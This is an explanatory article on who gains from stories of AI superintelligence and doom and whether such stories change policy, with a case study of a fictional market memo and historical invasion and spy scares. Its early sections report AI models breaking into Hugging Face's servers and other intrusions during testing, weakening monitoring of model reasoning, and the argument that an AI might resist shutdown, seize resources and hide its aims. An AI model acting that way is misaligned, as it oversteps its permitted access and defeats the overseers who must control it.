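# Stories about future AI as a tool of influence: who gains from tales of superintelligence and doom, and whether they change policy

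## What does it mean to say that a story about future AI serves its teller?

Stories about future artificial intelligence (AI) describe what increasingly capable machines will do, who or what will bring this about and, at least by implication, what people should do now. Some tellers promise cures and abundance, others warn of human extinction, and others dismiss both as fantasy. Critics have long said that the warnings serve the AI companies, investors, campaigners and officials who give them. The charge became central to American politics in September 2026, after senior staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the firms that build the most capable models, said publicly that their technology might escape human control.

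Stories about future AI can matter long before anyone knows whether they are right. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that common narratives set the terms on which a society negotiates over a technology, and so affect how people design, use and regulate it.

### The danger that the warnings describe

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. The standard account of how it could arise comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, quotes it in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024). Good imagined a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers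 now call this process recursive self-improvement.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Many people who expect superintelligence think the future depends entirely on alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims match human values. They think humanity will lose power permanently if alignment fails, and that AI will solve the remaining problems if it succeeds. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe this all-or-nothing position and argue against it in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

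In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour outlines the argument that people could lose control of a machine they had built, though he rejects its conclusion. A system can become very capable without acquiring good aims, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom stressed, and training may leave it with a goal that nobody intended. It then has a reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, since both help with almost any goal, and a reason to hide all this until nobody can stop it.

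In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that developers grow AI more than they design it. They repeat a simple optimisation step on a vast amount of computing power, he explains, and cannot fully describe how the result works. They can reward good behaviour in training, but they have no satisfactory theory of how it will carry over to unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's main check has been to monitor the reasoning its models write out, and Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable.

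An incident in July 2026 made the worry more concrete. OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, and Anthropic soon disclosed intrusions by its own models during testing. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) also reported that, according to observers, people had disabled some of the guardrails. Seymour's more basic objection is that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that "goal" is only a researcher's label for regular behaviour. His objection weakens claims of machine malice more than it weakens the practical worry, because the agents attacked Hugging Face whether or not they had goals.

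Estimates of the danger vary widely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10 to 20 percent, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a different and vaguer outcome. "Doom" can also include the use of AI to make biological weapons. Axios added that inside a lab, 10 percent may be shorthand for great uncertainty, whereas a passenger told that an aeroplane had a 10 percent chance of crashing would refuse to board.

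### How the story developed

The idea is much older than the companies that now tell it, and science fiction fed it throughout.

- 1951: The mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would eventually take control from humans.
- 1955: John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a proposal with which, as Rehak points out, they also sought research money.
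- 1965: Good described the intelligence explosion.
- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* set out the control problem at length. Fears of this kind formed part of the case for founding OpenAI the next year.
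- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted over 300 signatories, among them OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.
- April 2025: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In one of its two endings the machines kill humanity.
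- September 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide ban on the most advanced AI research. Arc Magazine gives Yudkowsky's odds of doom as 99.5 percent and Soares's as above 95.
- October 2025: More than 2,000 people signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The signatories listed in The Daily Beast's *‘Godfathers of AI’ Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* run from Hinton to Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist.
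- July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported.

The company warnings followed in September 2026. On 6 September Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the labs of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent.

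On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet, and he proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access; companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress; and governments would seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

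### Four claims in one

Someone who says that a story "serves its teller" may be making any of four claims:

1. The story benefits the teller.
2. The story changes what other people do.
3. The teller intends this.
4. The story is false.

Suppose a roofer knocks on every door in a street after a storm and tells each household that its roof will leak by winter. Two neighbours hire the roofer, one with cracked tiles and one with a sound roof. In both cases the roofer profits, and the warning changes what the owner does, as the roofer intended. Because all of this is true of both houses, it cannot show whether either roof will leak. Finding that out requires inspecting the roof. The roofer's interest is a good reason to ask for a second opinion, but it is not evidence about the condition of the tiles.

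A warning can also help a company whose staff never meant it to, and it can change policy in a way that harms its teller. People may also change their conduct in ways the teller didn't ask for. For example, a plea to slow AI down might persuade a listener to buy shares in AI companies.

The fourth claim is harder to test for a forecast than for a statement about the state of a roof. Ten more years of human survival would not refute someone who put the chance of extinction at 10 percent. Calling such a forecast "false" has to mean that the evidence does not support the stated odds. "AI 2027" presents a detailed scenario as a best guess and aims at predictive accuracy, but a scenario that detailed is almost sure to be wrong somewhere, and one missed date would not show that the broader picture is false.

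Participants in the 2026 dispute picked different claims from the list, often without noticing. Coxon denied the third in advance, writing in the resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted by Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, asserted it, suggesting that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Seymour argues for the first and fourth claims but not the third, granting that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), published in Jacobin the day after Seymour's article appeared there, accepts the first claim but not the fourth.

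A story can also benefit someone other than its teller. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported that Coxon wanted a pause in development, while the companies saw the post as a chance to present themselves as cautious leaders just when they needed new capital.

### Who tells the stories, and what each could gain

AI companies have the most obvious stake. Warnings may bring them customers, investors, a reputation for responsibility and influence over regulation. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a planned share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios found that many readers took it for either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Anthropic also has a legislative agenda. In June 2026 Amodei announced a proposed law on testing advanced models and a policy framework on job losses, and promised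 substantial financial backing. Yet warnings can also cost a company money. Altman said that OpenAI would postpone its own share sale until the next year while it focused on safety (Choe, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*), and the company also said it had paused training of its most advanced models.

Investors in AI companies gain if a story about AI's immense power raises the price of their shares, and lose if the same story leads to binding limits. Chip makers have a simpler interest, since they profit as long as AI companies keep buying hardware. Unsurprisingly, they tend to tell the reassuring story. *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (Zhou, 2026) describes large hardware companies publicly rebutting the warnings about AI.

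Safety organisations depend on people believing that the danger is serious. In his plan, Amodei calls on companies to take in evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and on governments to make the practice compulsory. METR and its peers would then gain access and authority. Campaigners can likewise gain donations, book sales and influence.

Critics of alarming stories about AI also want to attract readers. *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) opens with a request for paid subscriptions. That request does not refute Bode's argument, just as a share sale does not refute Amodei's. Sceptical accounts need the same checking as alarming ones. Rehak (2025) classed every existing AI system as useful only within a specific task area, which does not fit Pachocki's account of models that operate computers and carry out research projects.

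Politicians can gain from either story. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence when many Americans already resent AI over jobs, power bills and data centres. Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. AI investment has helped to drive the economy he presides over, and he has struck deals that tie it more closely to the technology firms.

### Three versions of the accusation

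The first version is that predictions of doom help sell AI. Serazio (2026) makes this case in a business magazine article, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, and Seymour makes it from the left. They argue that a machine powerful enough to destroy humanity is also worth a huge share of society's resources. Seymour calls this criti-hype, a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that accepts and spreads exaggerated claims about a technology's power. On the right, Sacks makes a similar charge against campaigners as well as companies with the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex", which presents alarm itself as a business.

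In the second version, stories of doom help AI companies win favourable rules. This would be regulatory capture, in which some or all firms in a regulated industry shape its rules for their own benefit. Critics on the left and right come closest to agreeing on this version. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, an essay that appeared in left-wing outlets, Stoller (2026) argues that the more immediate danger is letting the builders of AI decide how society governs them. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), from the conservative site The Patriot Post, accuses the companies of seeking an exemption from antitrust law to form a cartel.

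Both attacks target the second step of Amodei's plan, in which competitors would agree to limit their pace. Amodei concedes that some such agreements are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Sacks asked why a company that wants to slow down needs anyone's permission, and Bolt (2026) discussed the question approvingly in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. The companies' defenders answer that a firm that stops alone gives the lead to a less careful one. Sincerely concerned companies might give that answer, but companies hoping to form a cartel would give it too.

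The third version is that talk of doom distracts from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk pushes aside current dangers, such as military AI systems that already help kill people. Branko Marcetic makes the left-wing case in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), and Bode complains that the panic hides the collapse of the public regulators. The closest argument on the right is Trump's charge about China, where the neglected danger is a rival power rather than the companies' conduct.

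The second and third versions are in tension, because if warnings bring regulation, they are a poor way to avoid it. Both can be true only if the companies want rules for future systems, preferably rules they have helped to draft, and expect to escape rules on what they sell now.

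## How can a story about the future change decisions made now?

Since the early 1990s, sociologists have studied how people act on claims about a technology's future, mostly for technologies other than AI. They now call this field the sociology of expectations. Two of its standard works, Harro van Lente's *Promising Technology* (1993) and a 2006 review by Mads Borup and colleagues, treat a forecast as something people use, whether or not it proves accurate.

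### From promise to commitment

The process has four steps:

1. Someone voices a promise or a threat about a technology.
2. Other people accept it as an agenda. They stop asking whether the technology will come and start asking who will build it, and by when.
3. They commit money and people.
4. The commitment makes it costly to withdraw. Anyone who has built laboratories, hired staff and reassured shareholders would lose by admitting that the promise was mistaken, so they have a reason to repeat it.

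Van Lente stressed that once a promise is accepted, it becomes a requirement. A research team that has told its funders something is possible now has to deliver it, and rival teams feel they have to join in. A threat can work the same way. A government that believes a rival will build a decisive weapon first has as clear an agenda as one that believes a cure for cancer is possible.

Spending on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, fits this pattern. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) lists some of the commitments. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, partly to fund work towards AGI. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round by a private technology start-up. Stargate, an infrastructure project that President Trump endorsed,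 has a planned cost of $500 billion. Investors cannot easily recover money from a half-finished data centre, so its backers have a strong interest in maintaining the promise of AGI.

Nobody in this chain needs to lie. A fund manager who privately doubts that AGI is close may still invest, because rival funds are investing and the manager would look foolish if the rivals turned out to be right.

The theory would be wrong about AI if investors had waited for working products and then invested in proportion to sales. ChatGPT already had a mass audience when OpenAI raised its $40 billion, so the funding record doesn't show whether investors were responding to the promises or the product. A better test would be to find times when expectations changed but the technology did not, and check whether funding changed too. The claim that withdrawal is costly is easier to check, because it fails wherever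 companies and governments drop a disappointing project quickly and at little loss. The published cases probably make promises look more powerful than they are, because researchers tend to study technologies that attracted attention, and promises that everybody ignored leave few traces.

### Imaginaries, fictions and prophecies

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. It means a widely shared picture, backed by institutions, of a desirable or feared future built on technology. An imaginary is broader than an expectation, which is a particular claim, such as a date for AGI. The imaginary makes that claim seem natural and includes ideas about how people ought to live and who should be in charge.

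The concept helps to explain why some options never come up for discussion. If company leaders and officials all assume that AGI is the next stage of history, a proposal not to build it sounds eccentric before anyone has argued against it. But it is hard to show that a view of the future is widely shared, and speeches by a few powerful people are not enough. Surveys, budgets and laws would have to show that people beyond the promoters hold it too. If these showed deep disagreement, the concept would not apply.

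In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the economic sociologist Jens Beckert argued that when nobody can calculate the odds, investors act as if some imagined future were going to happen. He called such beliefs "fictional expectations". An investor's picture of 2035 is fictional in the sense that it describes a world that does not exist, as a novel does, but it can still turn out to be right. The standard view in finance is that share prices move when investors learn something new about profits, costs or policy. If that were the only cause, a text without such news would not move them.

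The sociologist Robert K. Merton described a stronger effect in a 1948 essay, "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". In his example, depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is insolvent, rush to withdraw their money, and so ruin it. The rumour becomes true only because people act on it. Merton's explanation does not apply if the outcome would have happened anyway, so it does not cover a bank whose bad loans would have ruined it without a rumour.

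Merton also noted the opposite case, a prophecy that defeats itself because people act to prevent it. Most warnings about AI are meant to work this way. If governments slow AI down and no catastrophe follows, we can't tell from that alone whether the warning was exaggerated or whether it worked. A warning can also help cause what it describes. Suppose two countries each hear that the other is about to build a dangerous AI system. Each may hurry and cut back on safety checks, even if neither had planned to.

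### Two readings of the companies' stories

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies Jasanoff and Kim's idea to two hopeful essays, Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age" (September 2024, about 1,000 words) and Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024, about ten times as long). Barkett read both closely for what they include, leave out and take for granted, and found the same four moves in each.

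Altman and Amodei both reject the role of prophet but then act as prophets. Amodei objects to AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation, then predicts that the human lifespan will double. Both also make AGI look inevitable. Altman places an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and sums up years of disputed research and heavy investment in three words, "deep learning worked". They admit risks but quickly return to optimism, as when Altman raises the loss of jobs and answers that most jobs will change slowly. They describe a future that nobody could reach without companies like theirs, but they leave out competitors, revenue and investors, and Amodei names Anthropic only twice in his essay.

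Barkett argues that competitors with different attitudes to risk would normally try to sound different, so these two must sound alike partly because of the position they share. Both firms are building a technology that few outsiders understand, with huge sums at stake and little regulation, and this kind of story justifies leaving them in charge.

Two essays are weak evidence for that conclusion. Company leaders often explain to the public why their work matters, and a pharmaceutical executive might make all four moves. Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressure may explain some of the similarity, and proposes studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next. Essays by people with no stake in an AI company would be a more useful comparison. If academics who expect AGI write the same way, the moves probably come from that belief and have little to do with the business.

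A reader determined to find self-interest could also dismiss every caveat as insincere. Barkett answers that a real caveat narrows the claims that follow it, which Amodei's opening remarks don't do. That is a fair test, but Amodei does set limits later in the essay, such as the slow pace of experiments in the physical world, and Barkett accepts these as a serious attempt to limit the forecast.

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that threats and promises about AGI have the same effect, since both hold people's attention and make a small group of firms look like guardians of the future. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints. In this account, hype about AGI does not, because its promoters speak of transforming civilisation at some undefined date, which nobody can check now. Belsunces Gonçalves calls this "deep hype". The paper is theoretical and uses selected statements by AI leaders to distinguish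 nine kinds of uncertainty about AGI, including what the word means, when the technology will arrive, who will govern it and whether humanity will survive.

Some of the paper's own examples count against it, because they are forecasts with dates, which people can check at least roughly. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, and in 2024 Amodei suggested that it could come as early as 2026. Altman's "a few thousand days" to superintelligence is a better example of deep hype, because it could mean eight years or twenty. The paper also wrongly places an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in AI training, after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023. The letter came out in March. Such errors matter here because anyone who claims that one statement prompted another has to know which came first.

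A more basic limit of both papers is that close reading can show how someone builds a story, but not whether anybody believed it or acted on it. Barkett acknowledges this, describing the two essays as attempts to establish an imaginary and offering no evidence that they succeeded. Finding an effect requires a record of what people did before and after they heard the story, and share prices provide one.

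### A fictional memo and a real fall in share prices

In February 2026 many investors blamed a fall in the American stock market on a piece of fiction. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) appeared on the newsletter platform Substack on Sunday 22 February. Citrini is a small investment research firm that James van Geelen founded in 2023. Alap Shah, an investor and AI entrepreneur, suggested the question the piece explores and helped work out the answer.

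The text is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In it, unemployment has just reached 10.2 percent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 percent from a peak of nearly 8,000 in October 2026. That would put the index at about 4,960, roughly 27 percent below its actual level the day after publication. A preface calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction".

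In the story, AI causes a crisis by working too well. Companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend part of the savings on more AI, which lets them dismiss more workers. One imagined company cuts its wage bill from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million, so its total costs fall by $15 million. The dismissed workers buy less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and turn to AI to protect their profits. Loan defaults spread from software companies to the private funds that lent to them, and by the end even the $13 trillion mortgage market is in doubt. Citrini made the story vivid by inventing headlines from real news organisations and naming real companies among those harmed.

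On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell 1 percent and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7 percent, as Choe (2026) reported in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*. Several companies named in the memo fell much further. The figures below come from Barchart's *Stocks finish sharply lower on trade uncertainty and AI disruption fears* and Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026).

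| Company | What happens to it in the memo | Actual fall on 23 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital One | Shares drop more than 10% over several weeks in 2027 | More than 8% |
| American Express | Loses well-paid customers to layoffs and fees to AI agents | 7.3% |
| DoorDash | AI agents find cheaper delivery services | More than 6% |
| Mastercard | Shares drop 9% in a day in April 2027 | 5.8% |
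| Visa | Shares drop with Mastercard's, then partly recover | 4.5% |
| ServiceNow | Shares drop 18% after weak results in October 2026 | More than 3% |

Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". Other news could also have contributed. On the Saturday, Trump had raised a planned tariff on imports from 10 to 15 percent. Before the New York market opened, Edwards (2026), in *Stocks sell off as traders wake up*, was already linking falling share prices to tariffs. Choe's report at the end of the day blamed tariffs and a general fear of AI competition, without mentioning Citrini. That fear was older than the memo. On 12 February the S&P 500 had dropped 1.6 percent as investors sold companies that AI might hurt, according to Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade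 rocks stocks again*. The 1 percent fall eleven days later could therefore have happened without a new cause.

Some companies had troubles of their own. IBM lost 13.4 percent, which Newsquawk's *US Market Wrap* (2026) linked to an Anthropic announcement. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, lost 9.8 percent while a new Anthropic tool for finding security flaws in code pulled down the whole sector. Investment firms such as KKR and Blackstone also fell sharply, but *Stock Market Update* noted that they had been under pressure since the previous week, when the Financial Times reported that the lender Blue Owl was restricting withdrawals.

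The falls in payment and delivery companies are harder to explain without the memo. It is not obvious why a tariff on imports would hurt a food-delivery app six times as much as the average large company. Barchart tied these falls directly to Citrini, and Newsquawk noted that the sectors Citrini had singled out all fell. The pattern across companies is therefore better evidence that the memo had an effect than the fall in the index is.

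This still does not prove that the memo caused the shares to fall. Citrini picked companies that it thought AI would threaten, and investors who had reached the same view on their own would have sold the same shares. The timing is also ambiguous. Both the memo and the tariff news were public by Sunday night, yet the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and rose briefly before it fell (Sosnick, 2026, *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*). A proper test would match each company in the memo with a similar one that Citrini left out, and compare their share prices minute by minute as the memo spread.

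The episode gives Beckert's theory some support. Citrini's memo reported no company results or government decisions, and its readers knew it was fiction, but some of them apparently sold shares anyway. A defender of the standard view could reply that a new argument is also information. The memo explained how AI agents might avoid the 2 to 3 percent fee on card payments, and an American Express shareholder who had never thought of this learned something relevant to the share price.

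Van Geelen's own explanation lies between the two. According to *"Alchemist" who earned 200%*, Fahrutdinov's summary of a Bloomberg interview, Van Geelen says that investors were already worried about AI and that the essay brought their anxiety to a head.

#### Was the scenario plausible?

Within days the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by Frank Flight, which Lichtenberg (2026) described in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Citrini had imagined layoffs beginning in early 2026. Flight replied that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11 percent from a year before, and that surveys showed daily use of generative AI at work holding steady. He also argued that replacing office workers on such a scale would take vastly more computing power, and that the extra demand would raise its price until people were cheaper than machines for some tasks.

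His main economic objection was that someone would still spend the gains from automation. When a company produces more at lower cost, somebody gains through lower prices or higher profits. Citrini observed that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods, but their owners do. Total demand would collapse only if wages collapsed and the owners also left their profits idle, which Flight thought contrary to all experience.

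Flight argues more convincingly against the speed of the imagined crisis than against its direction. Hiring figures from early 2026 cannot rule out a scenario set two years later. Workers could also do badly even if demand did not collapse. Lichtenberg reports that some commentators pointed to the "Engels' pause", economist Robert Allen's name for a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person rose but wages stagnated. Allen believes that Britain and the United States have been in a similar pause since the early 1970s.

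#### Did the authors gain from it?

Fahrutdinov writes that Citrini had not bet against ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express, and that its portfolio included Nvidia, Alphabet and the chip companies Macronix and MediaTek. Citrini was still not a neutral party, because in its memo Nvidia keeps earning record revenue and Taiwan, where Macronix and MediaTek are based, prospers while the American consumer economy fails. The firm also sells subscriptions, and van Geelen said he would not have given the memo away if he had foreseen the reaction.

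Some evidence suggests that Citrini did not regard the crisis as its forecast. Newsquawk noted that the scenario was not the firm's central expectation. Citrini Research (2026) also published a much calmer analysis, in which it called the broader economy solid and described weak hiring as largely a return to normal after the pandemic.

Shah's interests were different. Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) identifies him as chief investment officer of another firm, Lotus Technology Management. Citrini's portfolio doesn't show what Lotus held, so one firm may have bet on a fall while the other did not. Shah also runs Littlebird, which makes an AI assistant that automates tasks online. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* notes that this leaves him open to the charge of promoting his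 own business, since his scenario might come true if such assistants succeed.

Within two days of the memo's publication, its co-author Shah used the attention to go on Bloomberg TV and call on governments to tax windfall gains from AI to cushion job losses. In van Lente's terms, the memo had reached the agenda stage, because a large trading firm had written a detailed reply to it and Shah was proposing a law. The sell-off committed nobody to anything, since an investor who sells American Express on Monday can buy it back on Tuesday. A government that has passed a tax, or a company that has half built a data centre, cannot change course as easily.

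## Have alarming stories changed policy for their tellers before?

Governments have made lasting commitments after alarming stories about invasion, nuclear missiles, computer break-ins and man-made disease, and the tellers or their admirers have often claimed credit. The claim is easy to make because any policy that follows a popular story looks like its result. To test it, historians have to find out whether officials were already working on the policy before the story appeared, whether they took the story seriously, and whether the tellers got what they asked for.

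### Le Queux's invaders and spies

From 14 March to 4 July 1906, the *Daily Mail*, Britain's best-selling newspaper, serialised "The Invasion of 1910", a story by William Le Queux, a popular novelist who liked to pose as a spymaster. In the story, German agents wreck railways, a German army lands on Britain's east coast and shells fall on London.

Field Marshal Lord Roberts, a national hero, spent four months touring southern and eastern England with Le Queux to find likely invasion routes, and recommended the story to readers. Roberts led a pressure group for compulsory military training. The *Mail*'s owner, Lord Northcliffe, wanted sales. According to the history blog Airminded, he also hoped to stop the Liberal government's proposed Territorial Force, a part-time army that many Conservatives thought a poor substitute for conscription. Le Queux wanted stronger defences too, and was already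 among the highest-paid novelists of his day.

The serial added 80,000 to the *Mail*'s circulation (Morrison, 2025, *Staging the state of exception*), but its political results were poor. An official inquiry had concluded by 1905 that no enemy could land a force big enough to threaten Britain's independence. After the campaigns in the *Mail* and other papers, the government opened a second inquiry, which heard Roberts in person and rejected his case in October 1908. Britain created the Territorial Force that year and adopted conscription only in 1916, during the First World War.

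Earlier invasion stories had done no better. George Chesney wrote *The Battle of Dorking* (1871) to attract volunteers for the reserve, but recruitment stayed poor. In 1895 Northcliffe, then still Alfred Harmsworth, stood for Parliament in Portsmouth and ran a serial about a siege of the town in a local newspaper he had bought, but he lost the election. Erskine Childers implied in a postscript to his spy novel *The Riddle of the Sands* (1903) that he had pushed the government into improving its defences, but the plans he mentioned were already under way.

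Melby (2019) argues in *Empire and Nation in British Future-War and Invasion-Scare Fiction, 1871–1914* that people could treat these stories as entertaining spectacles in which they took part. If they did, high sales are poor evidence of fear. The sales of "The Invasion of 1910" are also in doubt. Moran and Johnson, in *In the Service of Empire*, repeat the usual figure of over a million copies, but Melby's source for that claim is a later book by Le Queux, the novel's author. Ailise Bulfin, in the journal *Critical Survey*, finds that the novel sold about as well as other bestsellers, although it attracted unusual attention in Parliament and the press.

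#### The evidence given in 1909

Le Queux had more success with spy stories. In February 1909 the *Weekly News* promoted his next serial, "Spies of the Kaiser", by offering £10 to readers who sent in accounts of their own encounters with foreign agents. Many wrote in, and Le Queux passed their letters to James Edmonds, who ran a tiny counter-intelligence section at the War Office.

Edmonds badly needed cases, because he was the main witness on intelligence for a committee the government had set up in March to find out how much foreign spying was going on in Britain. He admitted that neither the police nor the Post Office had ever reported a case to the War Office, but he still produced a rising count of suspected German spying, with 5 cases in 1907, 47 in 1908 and 24 in the first three months of 1909. Moran and Johnson found that Le Queux, described as a "well-known author", had supplied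 five of those 24. In one of them, Le Queux had nearly run over a cyclist who was studying a map in a country lane, and the man swore in German.

Five out of 24 is a modest share, but it understates Le Queux's influence if other informants had learned from his fiction what a spy looked like. Lord Esher mocked Edmonds by asking whether he was worried about the large number of German waiters in the country, but Edmonds missed the sarcasm, according to The Independent's *Early secret agents*. The *Daily Mail* was serious when it told its readers to refuse service from German waiters.

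In July 1909 the committee reported that it had "no doubt" that Germany ran an extensive spying system in Britain. The Secret Service Bureau, which later split into MI5 and MI6, opened in October.

Historians now agree that the extensive German spy system did not exist. Moran and Johnson put the German spymaster's network at no more than twenty poorly trained agents, who mostly watched rivers and beaches, whereas Le Queux had written of more than five thousand. Vernon Kell, who ran the domestic side of the Bureau, followed some false leads but then discovered real spies working for German naval intelligence. Andrew, in *The establishment of the Secret Service Bureau*, considers them a significant threat, while Morrison thinks most of Germany's agents were almost useless.

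#### How much credit does Le Queux deserve?

Moran and Johnson make the strongest case for him. They believe he completely deceived the officials and has a genuine claim to be called the "father" of British intelligence. But they also guess that without him the government would have taken months, or perhaps years, longer to see the need for a professional service. On that estimate, he mainly hastened the Bureau's creation.

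Morrison doubts that the most important official, Richard Haldane, the war secretary and chairman of the committee, was deceived. In 1908 Haldane had told Parliament that there was "not the slightest evidence" of a large German spy network, and in a private letter of 1909 he called the stories reaching the War Office almost always ridiculous. He worried instead about the public's nervousness, because he had built an army to fight overseas, and people who believed that Britain was about to be invaded would not want to send it away. At the committee's first meeting, before anyone had offered systematic evidence, he declared it quite clear that Germans were doing a great deal of reconnaissance.

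The Bureau's small size supports Morrison. It began with two officers and a tiny budget, which makes more sense as a way to ease a political problem than as a response to thousands of saboteurs. Edmonds also had reasons for alarm that did not come from Le Queux. Andrew (2009), in *Defend the Realm*, points to the naval arms race with Germany and to the reports of William Melville, a retired police detective who worked for the War Office. Melville had begun reporting on suspicious Germans in 1905, a year before "The Invasion of 1910" appeared.

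Edmonds and Kell gained more from the scare than Le Queux did. Edmonds gave the committee a draft of a tougher secrecy law, and in 1911 Parliament passed a new Official Secrets Act without debate. It let courts convict suspects on their conduct or known character, without proof of a particular harmful act. Kell then helped to draft wider emergency powers, including censorship and military trials for civilians. The scare had helped to produce these plans, but Liberal ministers resisted most of them until war broke out in August 1914, when Parliament passed them within days.

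In 1915 Le Queux publicly claimed that the evidence he had given the government had led to the Bureau's creation. By then officials no longer listened to him. He demanded police protection from German assassins, and the head of the Metropolitan Police judged him "not a person to be taken seriously".

### Science-fiction writers and "Star Wars"

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan ended a routine television address on defence by unexpectedly calling on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), aimed to shoot missiles down, largely from space, and critics named it "Star Wars". Some science-fiction writers believed that they had brought the idea to Reagan.

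*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for an international group called the Club of Rome, warned that humanity would exhaust the Earth's resources. The L5 Society, which Carolyn and Keith Henson founded in Arizona in 1975, responded that space had unlimited resources and campaigned for large settlements in orbit. The Space Review's *Forces of darkness and light*, which draws on the historian Peter Westwick's work, describes how in 1976 Keith Henson reluctantly opened a discussion of space-based anti-missile lasers. By 1979 he was no longer reluctant, because military money could pay for equipment that settlers would need.

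After Reagan's election, the L5 Society and the American Astronautical Society invited about thirty people to the novelist Larry Niven's home near Los Angeles for a weekend at the end of January 1981. The group called itself the Citizens' Advisory Council on National Space Policy. Jerry Pournelle, who often wrote novels with Niven, became chairman because neither of the expected chairmen could come, and he kept the position. *Organizing for Politics* (Michaud, 1986) lists the members, including the novelist Robert Heinlein, several former astronauts, the weapons physicist Lowell Wood, and John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research. Another member was K. Eric Drexler, who later became the best-known promoter of nanotechnology. AI and nanotechnology both had their own funding campaigns.

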